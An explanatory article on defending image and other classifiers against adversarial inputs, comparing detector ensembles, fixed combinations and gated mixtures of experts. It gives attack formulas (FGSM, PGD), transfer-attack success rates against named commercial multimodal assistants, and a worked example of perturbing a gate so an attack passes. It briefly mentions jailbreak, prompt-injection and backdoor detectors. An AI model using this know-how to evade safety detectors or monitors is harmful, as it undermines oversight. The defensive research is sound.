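# Gated mixtures of experts as a defence against adversarial inputs

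## What is a gated mixture of experts, and what is it meant to defend against?

A gated mixture of experts is a machine-learning system that runs several models, the experts, on the same input and uses a small trained network, the gate, to set how much each expert's output counts. Researchers have proposed such mixtures as a defence against adversarial inputs, which are images, programs, recordings or texts altered or composed to make a classifier get them wrong.

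The best-known adversarial input is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted its colour values by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The original and the altered copy look the same to a person, but according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3%.

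An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The limit on how far an attacker may change each value is called the perturbation budget, ε. Much of the research sets ε to 8/255, which allows a change of up to eight steps. The panda attack's changes were far smaller. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every colour value of every pixel.

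A change of 8/255 is small but sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured it on LPIPS, a scale of perceptual difference on which identical images score 0. The attacked images averaged 0.067. Re-saving an image as a near-lossless JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. A careful viewer could see the change on a minority of images.

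Altered malware must still run and altered text must keep its meaning, so these constraints replace the pixel budget used for images. Real attackers don't always use optimisation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector built as an ensemble of several models. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the images.

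### How an attacker finds the change

Most attacks on images start from the classifier's loss, L(x, y), a number that grows as the output for image x moves away from the true label y. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the whole budget in the harmful direction, once:

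x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

They argue that such a crude step works because the parts of a neural network behave almost linearly. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. This change grows with the size of the image even though the attacker's budget stays the same. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, so many tiny shifts can add up to a large one.

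Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They also trained networks on correctly labelled PGD-altered images, a defence called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8 out of 255, FGSM reduced that to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

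Both formulas use the gradient, which an attacker needs the model to compute. An attacker with full knowledge of the model has white-box access. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

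An attacker without access to the model can also build the attack on a substitute model and try it on the target. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their network with examples made by running seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under direct attack. Transferred attacks can also work on commercial systems. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 28.3% against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

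An adaptive attacker knows both the classifier and the defence, and designs inputs to defeat both. This is a stricter condition than white-box access to the classifier alone. In *VoteAlign*, for example, Wan and Yang (2026) gave their attacker the classifier's parameters and gradients, but the attack aimed only to produce a wrong label, and their detector scored the finished images afterwards. Such a test measures how well a detector recognises attacks that weren't designed to evade it. NIST asks for strong adaptive attacks because defences have repeatedly done well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

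### How researchers score a defence

A detector is a model that judges whether an input is an attack, whatever class the input belongs to. It gives each input an attack score, with higher scores meaning an attack is more likely, and flags every input that scores above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Wan and Yang chose their threshold using normal images. In their main test, the detector caught 99.97% of the successful attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images, a false positive rate of 0.027%.

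Papers in this area often report two summary figures. AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input; guessing gives 50%. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of harmless inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set just low enough to catch 95% of attacks.

A high AUROC alone does not show that a detector is usable, because the false positive rate can still be very high at the threshold needed to catch most attacks. For example, if a detector scores 90 of 100 attacks above every harmless input and the other ten below every harmless input, its AUROC is 90%. But to catch 95 attacks, the threshold has to be lower than every harmless input's score, so the false positive rate is 100%.

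For classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs classified correctly. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy known from any attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary classifier has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top entry has 73.71% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 defended models on that list average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy.

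The words "after a stated attack" matter because a better attack can only lower the figure. One RobustBench entry scored 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but images transferred from the model its developers had built it on lowered that to 64.20%.

### The mixture and its gate

Write fᵢ(x) for the output of expert i on input x, and wᵢ(x) for its gate weight. The mixture's output is the weighted sum

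y = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

The gate usually computes a raw number gᵢ(x) for each expert and turns these into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ(x) = exp(gᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(x))

Softmax makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1. Unlike the fixed weights in an ordinary average, each weight wᵢ(x) depends on the input x.

Suppose three detectors, the experts, give an image attack scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Their plain average is 0.43, which is below a detection threshold of 0.5. If the gate assigns them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each expert contributes its score multiplied by its weight, and the total is 0.63 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.70, which is high enough to flag the image.

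The modern form of the idea dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described a system of expert networks with a softmax gate. The weighted sum was older; they credited it to work by Hampshire and Waibel in 1989 and to a system of their own from 1990. What they changed was the training. Earlier systems compared the desired answer d with the blend of all the experts' outputs oᵢ, so the error was ‖d − Σᵢ wᵢoᵢ‖². Under that rule each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave over, and many experts end up working on every case. The 1991 paper moved the sum outside:

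E = Σᵢ wᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Now each expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. An expert that errs less than the weighted average on some case gains weight there, and one that errs more loses it, so the experts come to specialise. (The experiments used a logarithmic variant that trained better.)

The test was to tell four vowels apart, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks, but every system got 90% of the test cases right. In every run, all but two or three experts finished with weights of practically zero. This is an early case of what is now called gate collapse, where the gate sends nearly all inputs to a few experts and the rest go unused. Collapse is a serious failure for a defence that relies on having many different experts. In the same year, *Hierarchies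 of adaptive experts* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1991) extended the scheme to split the inputs into nested regions.

A soft gate gives every expert some weight. *A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification* (2026) uses one to combine three identically built networks that classify Windows programs, and *Divided We Fall* (2025) uses one in a defence against adversarial attacks. A hard gate keeps only the one or few experts with the highest gate values and sets the other weights to zero. This saves computation because the system need not run the experts it drops. But if the experts are detectors, a dropped one cannot raise an alarm, however high its score would have been.

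### Three designs with one name

The formula leaves open what an expert is, and papers on "mixtures of experts" mean at least three different things by it.

When a gate combines whole detectors, each fᵢ(x) is an attack score, and so is y. The mixture runs beside the classifier, which is unchanged. *MOMAT* (2026) uses this design to screen for jailbreaks, prompts written to get a language model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Three to five small networks each score the prompt, a softmax gate weights the scores, and a logistic function turns the weighted sum into a probability.

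A gate over whole classifiers outputs a label, and the aim is to get that label right despite the attack. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) calls this design a model-level mixture and presents it as a learned alternative to the standard ensemble. One RobustBench entry uses a mixing network to join two complete image classifiers, only one of them robust, and reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. A single classifier with the robust one's architecture, trained with the same number of synthetic images, has 93.25% and 70.69%, so the mixture is about two points higher on clean accuracy and a little under three points lower on robust accuracy.

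In the version familiar from large language models, the experts are layers inside one network, usually to save computation. They often sit behind a hard gate, and they output an intermediate representation that means little by itself. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a design halfway between this and fully separate models, in which five small experts each output class scores but all use features from one shared image network. An attack that distorts those features affects all five experts at once, which need not happen with fully separate models. Evidence about one of these designs therefore does not carry over to the others without further argument.

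### Why a mixture might help, and why it might not

The hope in all three is that different experts fail on different attacks. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past them all. The gate then has to put the weight on an expert that still works. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025), which applies expert layers to graph data, aims for a gate that recognises the pattern of the perturbation and activates only the experts that are robust to it.

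If all three detectors miss the same 10% of adversarial inputs, the mixture misses that 10% too, whatever its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave early reason to expect such overlap. They stressed that one adversarial image often fools models with different architectures and training data, and concluded that averaging models does little to reduce the vulnerability.

However, the overlap in failures seems to depend on how much the models differ. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, PGD images made on an adversarially trained copy of their network cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%. Images made on a copy with ordinary training cut it only to 86.0%. So two networks with the same architecture can have largely separate weaknesses, at least when attacks are transferred in one direction. Neither result comes from an attack aimed at both networks together.

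The gate adds another weakness, because it is also a neural network that receives the attacker's input. In the earlier example, the three detectors gave scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. If a perturbation changes the gate weights from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the combined score drops from 0.70 to 0.22 and the image passes, even though the detectors' scores are unchanged. A plain average would still have given 0.43. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) credits earlier work with separating the robustness of the gate from that of the experts, but notes that this work designed no attacks specifically for mixtures.

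## What do separate detectors measure, and how far does a fixed combination get?

A gate adds its own weakness, so it is worth having only if it outperforms a fixed rule for combining the same detectors. A fixed rule's performance depends on what the detectors measure and whether they miss different attacks. Of four image detectors published before 2024, one compares the classifier's outputs on two versions of an image, and the other three use values computed inside the network.

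Researchers tested these detectors on FGSM and three other attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, like PGD, but starts from the original image instead of a random point near it. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class, treating the boundary between classes as flat near the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the classifier gives the wrong label with a chosen confidence. DeepFool and CW usually make smaller changes than FGSM but take longer to run.

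### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, started from the observation that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, which leaves an attacker a lot of room. Their detector makes a simplified ("squeezed") copy of the image, runs the classifier on both versions, and adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities g:

score = Σ_c |g_c(x) − g_c(x_squeezed)|

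The score is 0 if the two outputs agree exactly and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different class each time. If the original gets 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the squeezed copy gets 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

One way to squeeze an image is to store each colour with fewer bits. Another, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, and a third, non-local means, averages similar patches. An ordinary photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after any of these. An adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so squeezing tends to destroy it and change the classifier's answer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the simplest squeezer rounds every pixel to black or white. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.3 then has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

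Rounding does not undo attacks that change a few pixels a lot. It caught only about 56% of the examples from one such attack, a CW variant, while a 3 × 3 median filter caught 89% to 100%, depending on the target class. Xu and colleagues therefore ran several squeezers and took the highest score. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless training images exceeded it, which required no examples of attacks.

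On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' best set of three squeezers caught 98% to 100% of the images from each version of CW, 77% of those from DeepFool and 55% of those from BIM. It caught only 21% of those from FGSM, the attack that takes the least computation. The false positive rate was 4.9%. They suspected that the larger changes made by FGSM and BIM survive the squeezing. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the detector caught 86% of successful attacks overall, with a false positive rate of 8.3%.

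### Three scores from inside the network

When a network classifies an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. An attack that pushes the image across a class boundary may move these activations to where ordinary images rarely reach. The next three detectors test for this in different ways. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2023) describe all three in *Unity is strength* using the same notation, where h(x) is the activations of one layer.

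**Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID)** measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one moves away from a point. The detector finds the k normal images whose activations are nearest to h(x), at distances r₁ to r_k, and computes

LID = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

If k is 3, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1.4, and neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. In the second case, no neighbour is close and all three are at similar distances. One expects this pattern for a point outside the region that normal images occupy, so a high LID suggests an attack.

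**The Mahalanobis detector** measures how far the activations are from the average μ_c of the nearest class c:

distance = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training images' activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. A shift of 1 adds 0.25 to the distance in a direction with variance 4, but 100 in a direction with variance 0.01. An attack chosen only for its effect on the label can shift the activations in these low-variance directions. Before scoring, the detector also changes the image slightly to reduce the distance, because this separates harmless images from attacks more clearly.

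**The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM)** learns a boundary around the training images alone, without needing a second class to contrast them with. It keeps some of the training points as support vectors vⱼ, and its output is

O(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−γ‖h(x) − vⱼ‖²) − ρ

Each term is large when h(x) is close to its support vector, so an image far from all the support vectors gets a low value. Training sets the constants αⱼ and ρ, and γ sets how close h(x) must be for a term to be large. Craighero and colleagues first rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance. In one test against CW, this raised the detector's AUROC from 82.6% to 90.2%.

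Each of the three detectors produces one score per layer and combines those scores with a logistic regression. Fitting the regression requires labelled examples of an attack, which feature squeezing doesn't need.

The table gives each detector's AUROC (%) when it was fitted and tested on the same attack. The figures are averages over two networks and three image collections, calculated from the results in the 2021 preprint of *Unity is strength* by Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues. The last row, ENAD, is their combination of all three detectors.

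| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 98.8 | 96.1 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 98.6 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| One-class SVM | 99.8 | 98.6 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| ENAD | 99.9 | 99.4 | 90.6 | 94.7 |

These detectors separate FGSM images from harmless ones almost perfectly, but they do less well on DeepFool and CW. Feature squeezing showed the opposite pattern, with CW easy to detect and FGSM hard. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different networks and attack settings, but a combination could exploit this kind of difference. Combining only the three internal detectors offers less to exploit, because they all do worse on the same attacks.

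### Why scores need a common scale

The raw scores of these detectors can't be added directly because they differ in range and direction. The squeezing score has a maximum of 2, while the Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit. The one-class SVM's output falls when an image looks suspicious, while LID rises. Even with the signs aligned, the score with the widest range dominates the sum. If one detector's scores on harmless images vary between 0 and 1 and another's between 0 and 100, ordinary variation in the second can hide the first detector's strongest alarm.

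One remedy is to convert every score to a number between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), a tool that looks for documents planted in a search collection so that they turn up for many unrelated queries, can do this before it adds its five scores with preset weights from 1.0 down to 0.2. Wan and Yang rescale each score s using normal images:

u = (s − b) / a

b is a reference value, and a is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores on normal images. In an average, subtracting b moves every combined score by the same amount, and the threshold can absorb that. Dividing by a is what matters, because it determines how much each detector influences the ranking. A logistic regression handles scale in another way, since a detector with large raw scores can get a small weight.

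Taking the maximum is more sensitive, as the squeezing results show. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone needed a threshold of 1.13 to keep false alarms near 5%, because it also changes the classifier's answer on many harmless images. The other two squeezers in the best set needed only 0.33 and 0.29. The combined detector used one threshold, 1.14, for all three, so a score of 0.8 from either of the other two would not raise an alarm, even though it is well above that squeezer's own threshold. The combination caught 84.5% of attacks, compared with 83.6% for the median filter alone. Xu and colleagues expected separate thresholds to do better.

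A detector also needs a final threshold that works on new images. Wan and Yang choose theirs to keep the false positive rate on such images below a target α, except with a small probability δ that the calibration images were unrepresentative. They sort the scores of n normal images and use the lowest score that gives this guarantee. Even the highest score qualifies only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so a target of 0.1% with a δ of 5% requires about 3,000 normal images. The guarantee covers only images drawn from the same source as the calibration set.

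### Averages, votes and maxima

The simplest combinations, averages and votes, need no attack examples of their own. An average uses the strength of every score. A vote turns each score into a yes or no, then flags the input if any, most or all of them are yes, depending on the rule. Flagging on any yes is the same as taking the maximum score with a separate threshold for each detector.

Suppose three detectors each catch 80% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless inputs, and that their errors are independent. The rules then give:

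| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Majority | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All detectors | 51.2% | 0.01% |

The majority rule looks best here, but only because the detectors are equally good at detecting every attack. If one detector recognises FGSM and the other two don't, a majority vote misses FGSM every time. A vote over specialists needs the "any" rule, which raises more false alarms with every specialist added.

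Both rules are still in use. *WAInjectBench* (2025) applies them to detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to take over an AI agent that reads it. It describes the same trade-off, with the "any" rule catching more attacks but raising more false alarms than the majority rule. *FIBER* (2026) includes a majority vote over 14 detectors of machine-written text as a baseline, and notes that the vote ignores differences in the detectors' reliability.

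Weights fitted to data can account for each detector's reliability. *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Fusion of Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) notes that this adds complexity and requires more data. For adversarial inputs, the data must also contain attacks, and someone has to choose which ones.

### ENAD: one set of fitted weights

ENAD, short for "ensemble adversarial detector", is the combination that Craighero and colleagues built from LID, Mahalanobis and one-class SVM scores. It takes each detector's score at four layers of the network, which gives twelve scores s₁ to s₁₂ per image, and puts them into one logistic regression:

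p(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ sⱼ)))

The weights βⱼ are the same for every image. ENAD flags an image if p is above 0.5.

The tests covered 24 settings, one for each combination of two network designs (DenseNet and ResNet), three image collections and the four attacks. The collections were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In each setting, a third of the images were normal, a third were adversarial, and a third had random noise added but were still classified correctly. The noisy images counted as harmless, so a detector could not succeed just by flagging any disturbance.

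Craighero and colleagues report that ENAD had the best AUROC and the best result on two other measures in 21 of the 24 settings, and was within 1% of the best in the rest. The gains were modest, however. In the preprint's figures, ENAD's AUROC was on average 1.0 percentage point higher than that of the best single detector in each setting. The average gain was 0.6 points on BIM, 2.0 on DeepFool and 1.6 on CW, with practically none on FGSM, where the best single detectors already scored close to the maximum. The largest gain was on DeepFool images from CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet, where AUROC rose from 85.2% to 89.4%. In that setting, ENAD ranked a harmless image above an attack a little over a quarter less often than the best single detector did.

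The paper attributes the gain to very low overlap between the detectors' predictions, but its comparison of the one-class SVM with the Mahalanobis detector shows more overlap than this suggests. The largest group of attacks is the one both detectors catch, and a smaller but substantial number are caught by only one.

Craighero and colleagues also gave the scores to AutoGluon, which tries many kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted trees, and combines the best. It never beat the logistic regression. Majority voting was worse in almost all settings. For known attacks, then, a combination with twelve fixed weights seems to capture most of the useful information in these detectors' scores.

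On new attacks, ENAD did worse on average than the one-class SVM, one of the detectors it combines. In a second experiment, Craighero and colleagues tuned and fitted everything on FGSM, the attack that takes the least computation to generate, and tested on the other three. They correctly report that either ENAD or the one-class SVM was best in almost all of these 18 settings, but ENAD had the highest AUROC in only seven. Averaging the preprint's figures over all 18 gives an AUROC of 87.1% for ENAD and 90.3% for the one-class SVM alone.

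The worst case was BIM on CIFAR-100 with the DenseNet. The Mahalanobis detector scored 98.1% and the one-class SVM 95.8%, but LID scored 31.5%, so it usually ranked harmless images as more suspicious than attacks. ENAD fell to 60.3%. When Craighero and colleagues fitted the detectors on BIM instead of FGSM, LID reached 98.1% and ENAD 99.5%. The layer scores therefore contained the information needed to recognise BIM, but the weights learned from FGSM were wrong for BIM.

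The likely reason is that attacks are easiest to detect at different depths. FGSM was easiest to detect in the middle layers and BIM in the last one, while the best layer for DeepFool and CW depended on the image collection. Any fixed set of weights therefore suits some attacks better than others. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that choosing weights for an unknown attack may be infeasible. This limitation is also the best argument for a gate in this evidence, since two good detectors were available for BIM and the fixed rule did not rely on them. But a gate trained only on FGSM might also fail to rely on them.

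The choice of training attack mattered again when they tested high-confidence CW images with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. In the setting they show in most detail, no detector fitted on FGSM could recognise these images. When the detectors were fitted on ordinary CW images instead, ENAD was best in one setting and second best in all the others.

### Several attacks on the same image

ENAD's tests used one attack at a time. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) used a harder test called MEAD, which Granese, Picot and others introduced in 2022. MEAD applies up to 13 attacks separately to each image and discards the altered copies that fail to fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on an image only if it flags every remaining copy. If a detector caught each of 13 attacks 95% of the time, independently, it would catch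 all 13 on only 51% of images.

The attacks differ in their algorithm and in the quantity they try to increase. An attacker can maximise the usual loss, either of two measures of how far the classifier's output moves from its output on the original image, or a measure of how undecided the classifier is. Granese and colleagues trained four small detectors, each on PGD images made with one of these four objectives. The detectors take only the classifier's raw class scores as input. Each is weak against attacks unlike those it was trained on. On one group of attacks, the detector trained with the indecision measure caught nothing.

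The combination has to work without knowing which attack it faces, and without any data for fitting weights. Each detector k gives a probability q_k that the image is an attack. The aggregator treats each detector in turn as if it were right, and asks how much would be lost by using a combined probability q instead. This loss is the regret:

D(q_k ‖ q) = q_k ln(q_k / q) + (1 − q_k) ln((1 − q_k) / (1 − q))

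It then chooses the q whose largest regret over all the detectors is as small as possible. This is a minimax problem, and a classical theorem allows the minimum and maximum to change places. The best q for any weights w_k is the weighted average Σ w_k q_k, so the problem reduces to finding the weights that maximise the average regret Σ w_k D(q_k ‖ q). The 2023 paper uses a general-purpose optimiser, starting from equal weights of 0.25. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, because the same maximisation gives the capacity of a communication channel.

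In the exact solution, only the detectors with the highest and lowest probabilities affect the combined score, because one of them has the largest regret for any q. With outputs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the combined score is 0.5, compared with a plain average of 0.43. The combined score generally lies near the midpoint between the two extremes. If one detector outputs a probability near 1, the combined score is therefore about 0.5 however many others output probabilities near 0, which suits a group of specialists. But a badly calibrated detector whose output is always close to 0 or 1 will always be one of the extremes.

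The weights depend only on how much the detectors disagree. They change from image to image, so this is not strictly a fixed-weight combination. It isn't a gate either, because the weighting is not learned.

For comparison, Granese and colleagues used NSS, a detector that measures statistical regularities of natural images. It was the strongest method trained on attack examples in the earlier MEAD tests. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with the false positive rate at 95% detection in brackets:

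| Attacks on each image | NSS, AUROC | Aggregator, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 attacks, ε = 0.031 | 83.0% (55.3%) | 82.3% (59.7%) |
| 12 attacks, ε = 0.0625 | 96.0% (17.2%) | 92.0% (29.6%) |
| 13 attacks, ε = 0.125 | 9.4% (99.9%) | 88.9% (40.8%) |
| 12 attacks, ε = 0.5 | 82.5% (100%) | 94.6% (9.7%) |
| DeepFool alone | 57.0% (91.7%) | 81.9% (54.8%) |
| CW alone | 56.4% (90.8%) | 53.4% (92.2%) |

The paper's headline gain of 79.5 points comes from the third row and owes more to a failure of NSS than to the aggregator. The thirteenth attack in that group is Square Attack, which changes the image at random and keeps the changes that work. NSS scores 9.4% against Square Attack even when it is the only attack. At ε = 0.031, almost exactly the common budget of 8/255, the aggregator does slightly worse than NSS, and to catch 95% of the attacked images it would have to flag 60% of harmless ones. Its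 advantage is that it has fewer complete failures, though it does little better than guessing on CW.

The test accounts for part of those high error rates. At the same budget, the aggregator scored 99.1% against PGD alone and 89.2% against FGSM alone, both with the usual loss. It scored 82.3% when it had to succeed on all twelve copies.

Adding a different kind of detector helped most. When Granese and colleagues added feature squeezing as a fifth detector, AUROC on the CW attack rose from 53.4% to 86.4%, which fits the earlier finding that squeezing is good at detecting CW. Adding NSS raised the result at ε = 0.031 from 82.3% to 89.9%, better than either NSS alone or the original four. But in three of the five cases they tried, NSS alone had a higher AUROC than the group that included it.

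The 2024 paper also gives an upper limit on the error for an unseen attack. The limit is the sum of the error on known attacks, a measure of how much the distribution of the new attack's images differs from that of the known ones, and a term for any disagreement about which images count as attacks. The second term can be as large as 2, and an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the limit is useful only for attacks that closely resemble the known ones. In the 2023 experiments, the aggregator did worse when an attack targeted all its detectors together than when it targeted them one by one, though Granese and colleagues later argued that attacking several overlapping detectors at once should be prohibitively difficult.

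### Combinations since 2025

More recent work supports the idea that a combination needs different kinds of detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system that recognises AI-generated images by merging five scores with boosted decision trees. Three of the scores come from separately trained versions of one detector with the same architecture. Two of those versions were the least diverse pair in the system, and the paper attributes independent errors to differences in architecture. The number of scores therefore overstates how many separate sources of evidence a system has. ENAD's twelve scores, for example, come from three methods applied to one network.

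The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a related problem, detecting models that contain a deliberately hidden backdoor. In both rounds examined, combinations of detectors from several research teams had lower error than combinations from a single team. In one round, five well-chosen detectors did about as well as the full set (a loss of 0.149 compared with 0.148). A random forest combined the scores, and it can give a detector more or less influence depending on the other scores, so the result doesn't show that fixed weights would have done as well.

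For adversarial images, the strongest recent result with fixed weights is *VoteAlign*, a detector by Wan and Yang. It protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by using three small models to score CLIP's internal activations. Two use activations from three depths of the network, and the third uses only the last layer. All three train on PGD images. Two get extra training on the 1% of normal images that they score as most suspicious, because those images determine how high the threshold must be.

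*VoteAlign* rescales the three scores, averages them with equal weights, and flags an image only if the average exceeds the threshold and a separate linear SVM also classifies the image as an attack. With any single score, a threshold low enough to flag an attack also flags every normal image that scores higher. The SVM can reject these false alarms using information lost in the averaging. Because it can only remove alarms, it cannot raise the false positive rate, but it may also reject some real attacks.

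In the main test, *VoteAlign* caught 99.97% of the PGD attacks, while the best competing detector, TTP, caught 95.56%. TTP also flagged 89 out of 100,000 normal images, about three times as many as *VoteAlign*. Both false positive rates are far below the 5% that Xu and colleagues accepted in 2017. Because the test compared complete methods, it does not show how much of the improvement comes from averaging and how much from the training or the SVM. The test attacks also had the same budget, 3/255, as the PGD images used in training, so the test is closer to ENAD's test on known attacks than to its test on new ones.

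## How does a gate decide which detector to trust on a given input?

Craighero and colleagues fitted ENAD's fixed weights to FGSM attacks, so ENAD did badly on BIM attacks even though two of its three detectors recognised them well. A gate could in principle have moved the weight to those two detectors.

Suppose three detectors score an image in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0 means 50% and a positive number means an attack is more likely than not. Detector A gives 2.0 (88%), B gives −1.0 (27%) and C gives 0.5 (62%). The gate computes the raw numbers 1.0, 0 and 0.5 for A, B and C. Softmax takes the exponential of each number (2.72, 1.00 and 1.65) and divides each result by their sum, 5.37.

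| Detector | Score | Gate's raw number | Gate weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| B | −1.0 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.98, which corresponds to an attack probability of 73%. The plain average of the scores is 0.5, or 62%. At a threshold of 70%, only the gated system raises the alarm. If the image is harmless, the gate has caused a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the three scores share a common scale. A's large contribution does not by itself explain why the image looked suspicious.

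This kind of gate uses positive weights that add up to 1, so the combined score always lies between the lowest and highest individual scores, here 27% and 88%. If all three detectors gave log-odds of 1.0, or 73%, the mixture would also give 73%, whatever the weights. But if their evidence were independent and attacks were as common as harmless inputs, the correct log-odds would be their sum, 3.0, or 95%. A logistic regression can learn to add scores in this way, but a softmax gate over the same scores can't.

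### How training sets the weights

In most designs, nobody labels which detector the gate should favour. Training compares the combined probability with the correct answer and adjusts the gate to reduce the error. Write sᵢ for the score of detector i, gᵢ for its raw number from the gate, and S for the combined score. The effect of a small change in gᵢ on S is

∂S/∂gᵢ = wᵢ (sᵢ − S)

In the example this is 0.52 for A, −0.37 for B and −0.15 for C. If the image is an attack, S should be higher, so training raises A's raw number and lowers the other two. If the image is harmless, training does the reverse. Over many examples, the gate learns which detector tends to be right on which kinds of input.

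A drawback of the factor wᵢ is that training hardly adjusts a detector's raw number when its weight is close to zero, even on an input where only that detector is right. If the experts are still learning, the corrections to each one also shrink in proportion to its wᵢ.

Some designs give the gate a more direct target by labelling each training input with either the expert that did best on it or the domain it came from. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* compares domain labels with the ordinary target. Its two experts locate objects in driving photographs, one trained on daytime images and the other on night-time images. The paper compares gate designs more systematically than most papers on defences do, though it doesn't propose a defence itself.

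The paper measures performance by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the system finds and labels objects more accurately. The best gate trained on the ordinary target reached 58.95%, and the best one trained on domain labels (day or night) reached 58.71%. The paper concludes that domain labels are worse because they restrict the gate to coarse categories. However, domain labels scored higher in four of the five settings it compares, by about 0.1 to 0.2 points. With differences this small, neither target is clearly better.

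For a defence, the equivalent of a domain label would be the method that produced each training attack. Developers can easily label attacks they generate themselves, but an attack made by a new method does not belong to any of the labelled categories.

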